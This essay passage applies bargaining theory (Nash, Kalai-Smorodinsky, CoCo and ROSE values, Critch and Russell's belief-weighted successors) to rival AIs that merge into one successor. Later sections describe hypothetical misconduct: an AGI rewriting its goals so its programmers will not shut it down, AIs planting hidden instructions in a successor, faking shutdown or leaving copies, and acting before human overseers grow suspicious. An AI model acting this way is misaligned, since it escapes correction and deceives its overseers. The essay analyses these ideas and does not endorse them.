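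*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for dropping the axiom, traces this problem to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each stage, considers only what can still happen. The successor with the coin considers only what can still happen, so it keeps abandoning its plan. The essay favours resolute choice, a theory Edward McClennen set out in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even when a later step looks bad on its own. A resolute successor would toss the coin once and make paperclips.

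If the AIs toss the coin before merging, their successor doesn't need to be resolute. A successor that cares only about paperclips won't want to toss again, and the two AIs that did want a toss have handed over everything they own. This departs only slightly from standard rationality, because neither AI is irrational by its own standards and the pair makes only one decision together. Dai concluded more broadly that we shouldn't expect AIs to be bound by standard decision theory, because it describes how an individual should choose, while an AI may have to represent a group.

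### When the rivals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem concerns parties with different goals but the same beliefs. Dai's example of the locked safe shows what can go wrong if their beliefs differ. Suppose two AIs find the safe, each 90 per cent sure of a different combination. As before, the contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the dollar it costs to try a combination is worth 2. If they don't merge, each will pay to try its own combination, because it values a 90 per cent chance of the contents at 2.7, which is more than 2.

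If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it will give each combination a probability of about 0.45. Trying either one is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than the dollar is worth, so the merged AI doesn't try the safe. Both original AIs can predict this, and each thinks it would be giving up a very good bet. They therefore refuse to merge, even though they want the same kind of thing and agree about what everything is worth.

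Critch and Russell show what a successor should do instead. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each, or to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Under the second plan, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer it.

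No robot with fixed weights can deliver this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Even at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot is indifferent between two of these options, it can't give both of them an expected 27.

Critch derived the general rule alone and then developed it with Russell. Under this rule, the successor must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how much an action would benefit that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the successor has since observed.

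Suppose the weights start out equal, and A gives some event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, or 0.125 and 0.875 after dividing by their total. The shifts accumulate. If the first event happens and then a second one with the same two forecasts also happens, the weights move to 0.9 and 0.1.

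The rule follows from the supporting-line result. When A evaluates a plan for the successor, it averages over everything the successor might observe, and each possible observation counts in proportion to the probability that A gives it. B does the same with its own probabilities. Since the successor can act differently after each observation, it maximises the weighted sum as a whole by choosing, after each observation o, the action that maximises

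w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

Here P₁(o) is the probability that A assigned to the observation o, and E₁[U₁ | o] is A's expected utility given o, according to A's own beliefs. B's terms are defined in the same way. After the observation, A's utility has the shifted weight w₁ × P₁(o). If the two sides have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and don't affect the choice, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

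In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, above the 2/3 threshold, so she gets the whole cake. In the safe example, a successor that follows the rule can spend each AI's dollar on that AI's own guess and give the contents to whichever AI guessed right. Each AI then expects as much as it did on its own, so the disagreement no longer prevents the merger.

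### Are such bets a good idea?

Critch and Russell hope that building bets into shared AI systems will make shared ownership more attractive. Nations that can't agree on how a jointly owned AI should act may build separate ones and end up in an arms race. Disagreement about the future can make a deal easier to reach, because each side expects to win the bet. For the same reason, a small war with a binding result could satisfy two rivals who both overestimate their chances in a full war.

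But some of the gains exist only in the parties' expectations. However the cake turns out, one of Alice and Bob gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas an equal split would have given them 20 each. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to bring each of them only 15. Similarly, someone who gave each combination of the safe a probability of 0.45 would think the merged AI was right to keep its money. The rule gives the parties the best deal in their own judgement, which may be a poor deal if their beliefs are bad.

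Critch also assumes that each side knows exactly what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. This is unrealistic if B has seen evidence that A has not, because A should treat B's forecast as information. A might offer B some of its weight in return for the evidence. If Harsanyi was right that equally informed rational agents reach the same probabilities, two AIs that could share everything they know would have no differences in belief left to bet on. But rivals may not want to share that much, and Critch notes that they may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get without a deal.

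If A assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, A's weight falls to zero and can never recover. Desai, Critch and Russell observed this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They tested the rule in a small simulation in which an agent moved across a grid on behalf of two parties who wanted it to reach different goals. The first party believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that moves would fail 20 per cent of the time.

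In the world where moves sometimes failed, the first move failed, so the first party's weight immediately dropped to zero and the agent headed for the second party's goal. In the world where every move succeeded, the agent also headed for the second party's goal at first, but it turned towards the first party's goal after eight moves. The second party had given those eight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so by then the ratio of the weights had moved about sixfold in favour of the first party.

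Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations based on the losing party's beliefs to estimate how much reward it would still expect at each point. Its expectations fell sharply once the agent turned away from its goal. Desai and colleagues point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment was tiny, and the parties in it could not act on their disappointment, so it provides no evidence about how often real parties would end the cooperation.

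The temptation could be strong even if both sides were glad to sign the deal. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI merge with equal weights, and the first gives some event a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.3. If the event happens, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the successor uses all hundred systems for paperclips. If it doesn't, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875, and the successor makes only thumbtacks. Beforehand, the paperclip AI expects 0.9 × 150 = 135 loads and the thumbtack AI expects 0.7 × 150 = 105, so both prefer this deal to a certain 100 loads each. But if the event happens, the thumbtack AI gets nothing, whereas a war would have given it an expected 48 loads. It will then want to reopen the deal, by force if it still can.

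## What decides how much weight each side gets?

Rivals can work out the weights from a deal once they have settled on it, but they need another way to choose the deal. Choosing one is a bargaining problem. *The Bargaining Problem*, published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, gives the best-known solution, which depends only on which deals are possible and what each side would get without a deal.

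### The Nash solution

Each party's gain from a deal is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

In the 100-unit example, war is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B. If A gets x units, its gain is x − 48 and B's gain is (100 − x) − 32 = 68 − x, so the best deal maximises

(x − 48) × (68 − x)

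The two gains always add up to 20, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains 10 units, which gives A 58 and B 42.

Now suppose that each side's utility is the square root of its share. War leaves the winner with 80 units, so it is worth 0.6 × √80 = 5.37 to A and 0.4 × √80 = 3.58 to B. The best deal maximises

(√x − 5.37) × (√(100 − x) − 3.58)

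The maximum is at about x = 59.2, which leaves B with 40.8. A's utility is then 7.70, a gain of 2.33, and B's is 6.39, a gain of 2.81.

The gains also determine the weights. At the maximum, a very small move along the frontier leaves the product unchanged. If the move raises A's utility by r and lowers B's by s, then r times B's gain must equal s times A's gain. The same move leaves a weighted sum of the utilities unchanged if each side's weight is proportional to the other side's gain. Here the weights are in the ratio 2.81 to 2.33, about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. Because this frontier is curved, a successor AI with exactly these weights would choose the 59.2-40.8 split without further instructions.

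Nash proved that his rule is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the chosen deal is on the Pareto frontier.
- Scale invariance: the deal stays the same if a party measures its utility in different units or from a different zero.
- Symmetry: if the two parties are in identical positions, they get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that the rule didn't choose become impossible, the rule still chooses the same deal.

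The proof starts by measuring each side's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the Nash deal is 1. Both gains are then 1, so the weights are equal, and no possible deal has utilities that add up to more than 2. If every pair of utilities adding up to 2 were available, the parties' positions would be identical, so efficiency and symmetry would give each of them 1. Removing the pairs that aren't actually possible still leaves the deal that gives 1 to each, so by independence it is still the answer.

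*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. In a simple model of this kind, each side names the share it wants, and they fight if the two demands are incompatible. Any split in the bargaining range is then stable, because neither side can do better by changing its demand alone. But if the sides are slightly unsure how much there is to share, asking for a little more adds a small risk of war, and this risk is the same whichever side asks. A side with less to lose from war would keep raising its demand, so the demands are stable only when both sides stand to lose the same amount. In the 100-unit example, each side again gains 10 units.

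### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Independence is the most controversial of the four properties. A deal that strongly favours A may be useful to A even if nobody expects to adopt it, because A can offer to drop it if B drops one of its own. Independence implies that A could lose all such deals without changing the result. One argument for independence is that it makes the result less sensitive to which far-fetched deals the parties happen to list.

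The Nash solution can also give a party less when its options improve. Suppose two rivals can gain 0 and 100, 75 and 75, or 100 and 0, or draw lots between these deals. The Nash solution gives each of them 75. Then a new deal becomes possible that gives the first rival 100 and the second 70. Whatever the first rival gains, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the new deal is now the Nash solution, so the second rival's gain falls from 75 to 70.

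Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with monotonicity, which rules out losses of this kind, and showed that the new set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their solution is based on the most each party could gain if the other got no more than its disagreement value. It gives both parties the same fraction of these maximum gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example above, each rival gains 75 before the discovery and about 77 after it.

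War is worth 72 loads of paperclips to the paperclip AI and 48 loads of thumbtacks to the thumbtack AI. The Nash solution is 100 loads of each, which is 28 more than war for the paperclip AI and 52 more for the thumbtack AI. The paperclip AI could get at most 126 loads, a gain of 54, before the thumbtack AI would prefer war. The thumbtack AI could get at most 114, a gain of 66, before the paperclip AI would. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each AI about 62 per cent of its maximum gain, or 105.5 loads of paperclips and 89 of thumbtacks.

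### A settlement that strangers might both find

*Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, looks for a settlement that two strangers could discover independently. It calls such a settlement "chaa", a made-up word. A chaa settlement stands out mathematically, helps both parties avoid a destructive conflict, and is "neutral enough that aliens would probably come up with it".

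The author avoids the word "fair" because it brings in human ideas about what people need and deserve. People dividing something fairly often ask who wants it more, whereas a chaa outcome depends on what each party could get without a deal.

The two can differ widely. Suppose only B has square-root utility, while A values every unit equally. The Nash solution then gives A about 69.5 units and B 30.5. B's share is smaller than the 32 units it could expect from a war, but B accepts it because it dislikes the risk of losing everything. A fair-minded judge might want to protect the more vulnerable party, but here B's fear of losing reduces its share by more than 11 units. B would therefore do better if it could convince A that it didn't mind risk, or change its own goals so that it actually didn't.

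The sequence starts from the CoCo value, short for cooperation-competition, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced in 2013 for games in which the players can pay each other. It is useful when it isn't obvious what the players would do without a deal. In the sequence's example, Alice and Bob sell hot dogs at a beach or an airport, and can earn the following amounts:

| | Alice at the beach | Alice at the airport |
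|---|---|---|
| Bob at the beach | Bob 50, Alice 100 | Bob 100, Alice 100 |
| Bob at the airport | Bob 50, Alice 200 | Bob 25, Alice 50 |

The CoCo value is found by splitting this game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players want the largest total, which is 250 if Bob goes to the airport and Alice to the beach. Each gets half, or 125. In the competitive part, each player tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. Both would go to the beach, where Alice would earn 50 more than Bob. The rule adds half of this lead, 25, to Alice's 125 and subtracts it from Bob's, so Alice should end up with 150 and Bob with 100. To reach these amounts, Bob goes to the airport, Alice goes to the beach, and Alice pays Bob 50.

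The same calculation gives the Nash solution in the 100-unit example. Half of the total is 50, and half of A's lead in a war is (48 − 32)/2 = 8, so A gets 58 and B gets 42.

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs have no money that both value, so the author extends the CoCo value with an imaginary currency. Each point on the frontier has weights that serve as exchange rates between the parties' utilities. The calculation converts both utilities into the currency, finds the CoCo value, and converts back. At most points, the result differs from what the parties started with. For instance, if both have square-root utility and split the 100 units equally, the calculation assigns A about 63.4 units and B about 38.2, which add up to more than 100. But at 59.2 and 40.8, it assigns each party what it already has. The author calls such a point a CoCo equilibrium.

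In a two-party bargain, the CoCo equilibrium is the Nash solution. John Harsanyi had reached the same general solution in 1963 while trying to extend Nash's rule to games without a fixed disagreement point. In his model, each side first decides what it will do if the talks fail, knowing that the two will then settle by Nash's rule. So each side chooses its threat for its effect on the settlement, even if it would never want to carry the threat out.

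### Why threats pay

Suppose B builds a weapon that destroys 30 more units whenever A wins a war. Winning would now leave A with 50 units instead of 80, so war is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to A. It is still worth 32 to B, because the weapon matters only when B loses. A settlement saves 100 − 30 − 32 = 38 units, and the Nash solution gives each side half the saving. A gets 30 + 19 = 49 and B gets 32 + 19 = 51. The weapon has moved nine units from A to B, although B never uses it.

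In this example, A's share is always half of

100 + A's value of war − B's value of war

Anything that hurts A more than it hurts B therefore increases B's share, while a weapon that would harm both equally doesn't change either side's share.

A can build a similar weapon, which destroys 30 more units whenever B wins. Suppose each weapon costs its owner 5 units. After subtracting this cost, the rivals end up with:

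| | B builds no weapon | B builds its weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A builds no weapon | A 58, B 42 | A 49, B 46 |
| A builds its weapon | A 59, B 36 | A 50, B 40 |

Whatever the other side does, A gets one more unit by building, and B gets four more. So both build, and they end up with 50 and 40 instead of 58 and 42. They still avoid a war, but they waste ten units preparing for one.

After deriving the solution, the sequence criticizes it mainly for this reason. When parties have more options than the two hot-dog sellers, one could gain by inventing ever more terrible things to do to others. One reply is that our disgust at such threats reflects empathy and existing agreements, and doesn't show that the theory is wrong about parties who have neither. That may be so, but rivals who want to save resources have a reason to look for a rule that doesn't reward threats.

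The author first suggested that the parties should count a threat only if the party making it would want to carry it out when the talks failed. This would exclude a weapon whose use leaves its owner worse off, but B loses nothing by using its weapon once it exists. Many fallback plans can also pass the test, and the parties would have to agree on one.

### The ROSE value

The same author later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. The parties imagine that one of them, chosen at random, acts first. The first mover assumes that the other will do whatever is best for itself, and ignores any threat to do otherwise. It offers the other just enough to go along with the plan that creates the largest total. The ROSE value is the average of the results from the two possible orders.

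Suppose Bob has three possible actions and Alice can do nothing except pay him. Bob's favourite action is worth 41 to him and nothing to Alice. A cooperative action is worth 30 to Bob and 40 to Alice. A spiteful one is worth 40 to Bob and −60 to Alice. Under the CoCo value, Bob threatens to take the spiteful action, then takes the cooperative one for a payment of 55. He ends up with 85 and Alice with −15. Under the ROSE value, Alice ignores the spiteful action because Bob wouldn't choose it for its own sake. She pays him 11 for the cooperative action, so he ends up with 41, the same as from his favourite action, and she ends up with 29.

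Under the ROSE value, a player thus gains nothing from a button that simply destroys someone's utility. However, the ROSE value doesn't fully protect against conditional threats, which cause harm only if the victim refuses a demand. B's weapon is a conditional threat because it goes off only in a war. In a bargain over a fixed number of equally valuable units, the ROSE solution makes each side fall equally far short of the best deal it could get without driving the other to war. Without the weapon, those best deals are 68 units for A and 52 for B, so the ROSE solution is 58-42, with each side ten short. The weapon raises B's best deal to 70, which moves the ROSE solution to 49-51, the same as Nash's.

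The protection is better when war is extremely destructive. Suppose war would also ruin things the rivals already own, so that it is worth −10 to A and −20 to B. Either would rather give up all 100 units than fight, so the best deal each side could get is all 100 units. The ROSE solution is then an equal split, while the Nash solution is 55 for A and 45 for B. If B builds a weapon that makes war worth −50 to A, the Nash solution changes to 35 for A and 65 for B, but the ROSE solution stays the same. Under ROSE, B therefore gains nothing from making war worse for A once A would already rather surrender than fight.

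Another problem with ROSE is that it may have several solutions. When the parties value different things, their shortfalls must be equal after each is multiplied by the weight that fits the deal. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs, whose best deals are 126 and 114 loads, have three such points: 99 loads of paperclips with 100.5 of thumbtacks, 100 loads of each, and 109.5 with 81. At the last, the paperclip AI falls 16.5 loads short and the thumbtack AI falls 33 short. The weights there are 2/3 and 1/3, so both weighted shortfalls are 11.

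The author suggests that the parties could bargain again over the possible solutions, and repeat this until the remaining differences are tiny, but isn't sure how to specify the disagreement point for each round. The author also hadn't proved that every game without money has a ROSE solution, and presents the value as an improvement rather than a finished answer.

### How much do the solutions agree?

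*Unifying Bargaining* says in its introduction that it will prove that the CoCo value, the Nash solution and the Shapley value are equivalent. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group produces. Each member receives the average amount it adds to the total when members join one at a time in random order. In the 100-unit example, A adds 48 if it joins first, because it could get 48 from a war, and 68 if it joins after B. The average is 58, as before.

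The sequence shows that all three are special cases of Harsanyi's general solution, each for a different class of games. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) supports the link between two of them. It applies a similar split to bargaining problems and proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies an axiom based on that split.

This mathematical connection is weaker evidence than it would be if the rules rested on unrelated assumptions. Harsanyi set out to extend Nash's rule, so it is not surprising that he got Nash's answer in the cases Nash had covered. Kalai and Smorodinsky began with equally plausible assumptions and got a different answer.

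Different bargaining solutions can give the same split in a simple problem. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a solution "standard" if it is symmetric and scale-invariant and never chooses a deal that both parties could improve on. When the deals better than war form a triangle with the disagreement point at its corner, any standard solution chooses the midpoint of the opposite side. The 100-unit example has this form, so every standard solution gives 58 and 42. With square-root utilities, the Nash solution gives A 59.2 units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 59.0, a difference that seems negligible.

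The gap is wider for the AIs that want different products:

| Rule | Loads of paperclips | Loads of thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nash and CoCo | 100 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 105.5 | 89 |
| Equal gains, load for load | 108 | 84 |
| ROSE | 99, 100 or 109.5 | 100.5, 100 or 81 |

Equal gains are an example of the egalitarian solutions that Samet and Kalai (1985) extended to larger groups in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*. Given some other weak assumptions, these are the only monotonic solutions for such groups. But the parties have to agree on how to compare their utilities. If the AIs treated a load of paperclips as equivalent to half a load of thumbtacks, equal gains would mean 115.2 loads of paperclips and 69.6 of thumbtacks, so the paperclip AI would have every reason to propose this comparison.

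Two rivals who both want a neutral rule may therefore still disagree about which rule is neutral. Suppose the paperclip AI insists on equal gains, load for load, and the thumbtack AI insists on the Nash solution. The paperclip AI wants 108 loads and the thumbtack AI wants 100, and no deal gives them both. If neither gives way, they fight over a difference of 8 loads of paperclips and 16 of thumbtacks, even though both would do much better under either proposal than in a war.

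The two AIs could toss a coin between the two proposals. The expected result is 104 loads of paperclips and 92 of thumbtacks, which is also on the frontier, so the toss wastes nothing. But they would have to agree to the toss and to its odds, and an AI that thinks the other will give way has no reason to accept a toss.

There is also an argument that the two AIs would end up at the Nash solution. The paperclip AI can accept 100 loads, or it can hold out for 108 and risk falling to 72 in a war. Holding out is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 8/36, or 22 per cent. For the thumbtack AI, whose alternative to holding out is accepting 84 loads, the limit is 16/52, or 31 per cent. If the side that can tolerate less risk makes the next concession, the paperclip AI must concede. In general, this procedure favours the proposal with the larger product of gains, so repeated concessions lead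 to the Nash solution. The argument assumes that each AI knows the other's limit and has not bound itself to its demand.

Harsanyi remarked that his general solution might not be unique when there are more than two parties, although the sequence's author couldn't find an actual example. The result can also depend on who counts as a party. If two parties are both necessary for a project, the Shapley value gives each of them half the proceeds. But if one splits into two agents that are both necessary, there are three equal contributors, and those two together receive two-thirds. An AI that could copy itself, and give each copy control of something essential, might try to gain weight this way. The others would need a rule about whether a group of copies counts as one party.

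### Parties with nothing to threaten or offer

When A has a 99 per cent chance of winning, the Nash solution gives B 10.8 of the 100 units if war would destroy 20, and about 1.5 if war would destroy one. If A is certain to win and war would destroy nothing, B gets nothing.

Even if B can't fight at all, it could still gain by having something useful to offer. Suppose A can produce 120 units with B's help and only 100 without it. Each then receives half of the extra 20, so B gets 10. If A can do B's work itself, B gets nothing.

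In larger groups, the Shapley value likewise gives nothing to a member that adds nothing to any coalition, however badly it needs help. The sequence treats this as a desirable property of a rule for dividing resources. One practical reason to agree is that if parties that contributed nothing were entitled to a share, anyone could demand extra shares for objects or imaginary people. But the same rule would exclude people whose work had become worthless because AI could do it more cheaply.

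People without bargaining power would get something only if a party with bargaining power cared about them. If one party, A, wants them to live well, a successor that pursues A's goals will spend resources on them. The amount depends on how much A cares, A's weight in the merger, and what else A wants. If humans could neither threaten nor help any of the merging AIs, and none of those AIs shared human goals, humanity would get nothing under these rules.

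## Why merge into one agent instead of signing a treaty?

Rivals can often get the same result from a treaty as from a merger. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs can get 110 loads of paperclips and 80 of thumbtacks by dividing the hundred star systems and then swapping 20 for 20. They can also get these amounts, on average, by building a successor AI with weights chosen by lot. So the case for merging depends on what resources each method requires and how badly it can go wrong.

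### Trading costs and agency costs

Dai took the comparison from economics. Two companies that trade with each other have to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs, which arise because the people who work for a company have goals of their own. Managers may expand their departments for status, staff may shirk, and for as long as the company exists, it has to pay someone to watch them.

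Two AIs that trade, like two companies, have agency costs, which are the resources lost to conflicting interests and to monitoring each other. A successor built to pursue only the agreed goals avoids these losses, and its makers need to check it only once. Suppose that policing a treaty would take two units of resources a year, while building and checking a successor would take 30 units once. After 15 years, the merger would have used fewer resources than the treaty, and AIs that plan for billions of years would accept a far larger one-off expense.

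A merger also recovers the missed opportunities. Suppose B owns a machine that is useless to B but worth either 4 or 10 units to A, with equal probability, and only A knows which. If B asks for just under 10 units, it makes a sale half the time and earns about 5 on average. If it asks for just under 4, it always makes a sale but earns less than 4. So B asks for the higher price, and half the time the machine goes unused even though A could have gained 4 units from it. B can't solve this by asking A what the machine is worth, because A would say 4 in either case. A successor that owned everything would use the machine whether it was worth 4 or 10.

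### How far would the merging go?

The same reasoning applies to the merged AI and its next rival, which is how Dai arrived at a single world agent. Companies don't usually grow this way, partly because their internal costs grow faster than they do. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGIs would largely escape this limit. Copies of one AGI have the same or nearly the same values, so they can ask each other for information and expect an honest answer.

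The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that some coordination problems would remain even if every part of an organisation wanted the same thing. In his experience, a large company's plan was too big and complex for him to understand easily, and explaining all of it to everyone could take a great deal of work. Dai answered that an organisation with fully loyal parts could run its divisions almost as separate companies and coordinate them only when that was worth the effort. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had written that coordination can be poor even when values match perfectly, and Dai couldn't find an explanation of what other obstacles Hanson had in mind.

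Dai's answer seems right about merging. If distance or complexity makes central control difficult, a single owner can respond by leaving most decisions to its local parts. The difficulty doesn't give those parts a reason to become rivals.

Dai wasn't sure who would do the checking when only two blocs were left. That problem arises only if the blocs rewrite their own goals. If they build a successor together, they don't need a third party, as long as both can watch the construction and understand what they see.

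### The merger, step by step

A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 LessWrong post, proposed that the two AIs agree on a design for a joint AI, build it in a place they both monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. The commenter thought the AIs could arrange this so that any deviation by one would help the other.

While the rivals negotiate the design, each can lie about its strength or goals. If B dislikes risk, for instance, it can raise its share under the Nash solution from about 30 of the 100 units to 42 by hiding this from A. A weaker side might also drag out the talks while it builds its forces. To deal with hidden strength, the proposer suggested a conditional promise that the rivals would write into the successor while both watched. This doesn't stop B from lying about its attitude to risk, because the successor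 might never discover the lie.

During construction, one side could plant a hidden instruction that makes the successor work for that side alone. The main defence is for all sides to monitor the construction together. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that an AI can fake the source code it claims to be running, but that it's harder to deceive someone who builds a new AI inside a test environment and can see its workings. Dai also expected a new AI to be much easier to check than an existing one.

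But watching helps only a party that can follow what is happening. Gatlen, a LessWrong writer, doubts that a much weaker AI could tell whether a stronger one was deceiving it. The weaker AI would want better terms to make up for the risk, and the stronger one might refuse them. In the 100-unit example, B expects 32 units from a war. If A offers it 42 units through a successor, B should accept only if it thinks the chance of a trick is below 24 per cent, since a trick would leave it with nothing. A would offer at most 52 units, because it expects 48 from a war. If B puts the chance of a trick above 38 per cent, it should reject any offer A would make, even if A is honest.

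Transferring resources gradually protects both sides against open cheating. Suppose A holds 60 units and B holds 40, and in each of twenty rounds A gives the successor 3 units and B gives it 2. If A keeps its 3 units in one round, B can stop too, so A gains very little. After ten rounds, the successor holds 50 units, A holds 30 and B holds 20. If A then quits, a faithful successor could side with B, and A would face 70 units with 30. Some things can't be divided this neatly, because a decisive weapon has to change hands at a particular moment and an AI that hands over a secret still knows it.

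Gradual transfer doesn't protect against a hidden instruction in the successor. A party that planted one has an incentive to deliver its share on time, wait until the successor owns everything, and then use the instruction. The procedure therefore depends heavily on inspecting the successor while it is being built.

Both originals are supposed to shut down at the end. A critic in the discussion objected that one of them could pretend to. An AI could also leave a copy of itself somewhere. But by then, a surviving original or copy would have nothing to fight with unless it had held something back or knew a way to take over the successor.

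The critic also said that almost every business deal he had known involved some cheating, and that the cheating was new every time. The proposer replied that an AI, rather than people, could devise a very secure merging process. But a more capable AI would also be better at finding ways to cheat, so this reply is not very reassuring when the rivals differ greatly in ability.

### Can an AI's goals be taken out and combined?

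The procedure assumes that two AIs can combine their goals. In 2019, commenters on Dai's post about AIs that coordinate easily questioned this. One objected that an advanced AI might behave as if it had a utility function without having one that anyone could write down, because its goals might be somewhere inside a neural network.

Dai answered that the AIs could merge without writing anything down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that represent their goals, then train a successor to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would still have to look inside those parts to set the weights, because two networks may score outcomes on different scales. Some AIs' goals might be too entangled to isolate, but Dai expected AIs with separable goals to be nearly as intelligent and to outcompete them because they could merge. Another commenter doubted that the ability to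 cooperate is always an advantage, since organisms can do well in evolution by enjoying the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that both sides do their part.

Gatlen is more pessimistic. He thinks an AI's values are fused with its whole architecture, and he gives a 90.1 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy. He describes such numbers as intuition, so the decimal place means little. The delay matters because in that time human overseers might become suspicious or someone might build a more capable AI.

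AIs without separable goals could still negotiate and train a successor with compromise values, but it would be harder to tell whether the successor had learned the right compromise. Checking this would probably be easiest for AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, and hardest for an AI that cares about everything humans care about.

Dai noticed a related problem for AI safety. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning they let people shut them down or change them. A corrigible AI apparently couldn't merge with one that isn't, or with one that is corrigible in a different way, because the successor can't both obey its overseers and be free of them. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible AIs may lose out to ones that aren't.

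### Is bargaining or enforcement the harder part?

Another commenter on that post called bargaining over how to divide the gains a big obstacle to human cooperation. The commenter granted that AIs might be better than humans at bargaining, as at everything else, but asked what would make it easier for them. Dai thought enforcing deals was usually harder than bargaining. Large companies waste much effort because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop shirking and infighting. Academics chase publications because a university can easily check whether someone has published a paper, but not whether they are working on the most important problem.

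The commenter offered as counterexamples two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. But he then reasoned that two sides could avoid a war if both knew who would win. The reply was that this, too, depends on enforcement. Suppose country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll, it can still go to war. That raises B's total risk of conquest to 0.99, so B is better off refusing the roll.

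A merger helps much more with enforcement than with bargaining. Once the successor controls everything, neither side has the means to break the deal. But before the rivals can build it, they have to agree on how much weight it will give each side's goals, and that choice covers all their resources for all time. Under a treaty, they can settle one border or one swap and leave the rest for later. If bargaining is the harder part, merging may be less attractive than a series of small treaties.

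### Changing one's own goals

Instead of building a successor, both AIs could keep their resources and adopt the same mixed goal. An AI that wants only paperclips would normally refuse to change its goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe when it might agree. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, which will usually happen only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

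In one thought experiment, programmers are thinking of turning off a paperclip-making AGI. The AGI could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

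The ability to change goals can also make an AI harder to trust. People have a reason to keep promises because breaking them damages their reputation. An AI could break a promise and then visibly rewrite itself to be honest. Miller and colleagues conclude that others should rely less on an AI's concern for its reputation. They also expect others to distrust an AI that could make itself honest but hasn't.

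The AI would do best if it convinced its partner that it had changed its goals when it hadn't. It might even change its goals sincerely after hiding a program that would later change them back. Its new self wouldn't want this and would have to spend resources searching for such a program, without being sure that its own memories were accurate. Its partner would have the same worry. This kind of merger therefore lacks the main advantage Dai claimed for a successor, because the partner has to check an AI that already exists and had every opportunity to prepare.

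Even a sincere change of goals can turn out badly. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI agree to value both products equally, and then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. War would leave them with 50 loads of each product, while joining the third AI would mean 300 loads of thumbtacks and no paperclips. With equal weights, war scores 50 and joining scores 150, so both join. The former paperclip AI agreed willingly to each change, and it now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

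The AI could have guarded against this by accepting the first change only with a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But its partner may prefer an ally without such a rule. If the AI's past goals have made its current goal easier to change, the partner will trust it less, since its new liking for thumbtacks might not last. A successor AI with the same equal weights could face the same third party, so its makers would have to agree in advance how it should deal with threats.

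### Guarded borders and lotteries

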